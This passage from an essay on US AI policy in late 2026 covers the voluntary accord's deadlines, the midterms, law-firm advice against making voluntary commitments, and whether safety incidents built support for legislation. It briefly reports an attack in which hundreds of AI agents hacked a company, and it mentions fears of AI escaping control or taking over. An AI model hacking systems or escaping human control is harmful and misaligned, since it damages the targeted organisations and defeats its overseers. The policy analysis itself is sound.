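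Much of what governments did about AI between July and December would have happened without the scandal, so a list of those actions would overstate its effect. It is also unclear how much the scandal contributed to the accord, because Trump already preferred voluntary review in June.

### After the election

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The 3 November election improved his chances by giving Democrats both houses of Congress from January. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

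That figure is hard to interpret because a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid that AI will escape human control could both have said yes. It also doesn't show that either had heard of the accord. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* mentions an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans couldn't say which party had the better plan for AI. This suggests that neither party had persuaded people that it knew what to do.

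Politicians acted as if the demand for regulation was real. In November, House members of both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write AI bills and respond quickly when AI systems fail. The new version of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build better AI. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for a law that would let the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

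Democrats may still delay AI legislation themselves through disputes over committees, which can slow a law as much as lobbying can. Some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

The accord was only beginning to take effect. On 3 December the administration met the companies to set dates for some of the accord's milestones. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

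These deadlines are short, and the meeting suggests that the administration wanted more than a ceremony. But the auditors are supposed to start a month before the companies have to agree on minimum standards, which is an odd sequence. Without those standards, auditors can still check whether a company's controls do what the company claims, but they would find it harder to judge whether those controls are adequate.

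### When a promise becomes a risk

The election also changed the risks of making voluntary commitments. On 17 November the law firm WilmerHale advised its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that congressional oversight would increase and that they should "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". It also told them to check that such commitments matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

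The warning makes sense because a company that promises an independent audit gives committee chairs an easy question to ask, and a poor answer would help anyone who wants a law. The exposure argument usually relies on researchers or campaigners to find out whether companies have kept their promises, but a committee that can subpoena documents can do this better. An opposition party without a majority generally can't issue subpoenas, so the promise was riskier for the companies after the election than when they signed.

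The obvious way for companies to reduce this risk is to promise less. SB 53 gives them a similar reason to write vague safety frameworks. If many clients follow WilmerHale's advice, legislators will have fewer promises to turn into law, but lobbyists will also have fewer to offer in place of legislation.

### Did companies sign to avoid a law?

Some people openly recommend self-regulation as a way to avoid government regulation. The City Journal article accepts that AI needs regulation but argues that nobody in government can or should design it. It recommends that companies write their own rules together, and quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". This is close to the economic model by Maxwell and his co-authors, in which companies regulate themselves just enough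 that campaigning for a law is no longer worthwhile.

The accord fits that model in some ways. Pressure for a law rose sharply in September, and by the end of the month companies had promised audits that legislators had struggled to impose. The model explains Nvidia and Meta best, because Jensen Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. It explains Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because companies that want to stop a campaign for regulation don't usually join it.

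The companies may have thought that some promises were better than none, or that it would be unwise to refuse a president who wanted a signing ceremony. A company can also have several motives. OpenAI could sincerely want mandatory testing while hoping that the accord would spare it something stricter.

### Did the incidents strengthen the case for law?

According to the exposure argument, people will want a law more when they see voluntary safeguards fail. Reuters reported a sudden groundswell of support for federal intervention after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The response in Congress also supports this prediction, since a Republican senator opened an investigation and several members cited the incidents in support of bills. Hawley also argued for mandatory testing of models before release.

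But an attack on a real company persuaded people, and no safety plan had to reveal its own limits for that to happen. Web searches turn up no senator who quoted Hobbhahn's post or the Future of Life Institute's low grades in these debates. Careful criticism of a plan probably motivates people much less than news that hundreds of AI agents have hacked a company. Such criticism may matter more later, when legislators have to decide what the law should require.

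At the same time, communities were fighting data centres, people feared for their jobs, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly warned about safety reviews, and the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for oversight. Any of these could have increased support for regulation without the incidents, and they aren't independent of one another. Amodei's essay, for example, might have had fewer readers in a quieter year.

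The response was also much slower than some had hoped. Akash had cited the Patriot Act to show that government can act within weeks, but five months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress had passed no AI safety law. Barnett was right that society wouldn't ignore AI risk, but Hobbhahn's assumption of no major US legislation had held for almost two years.

The incidents may have been too small to get a law passed. Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", and Schatz thought that the Senate should return to Washington before the election only if AI caused a catastrophe. If they are right, evidence that safeguards have failed may put a law on the agenda, but Congress may wait for something worse before passing it. Like Ball's preference for waiting, this is dangerous if the worse event is an AI takeover.

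Senator Andy Kim treated the companies' efforts and a law as compatible. In his 29 September speech for Warner's bill, he cited the recent incidents and the steps some companies had taken in response, and said the bill could be "part of a comprehensive approach".
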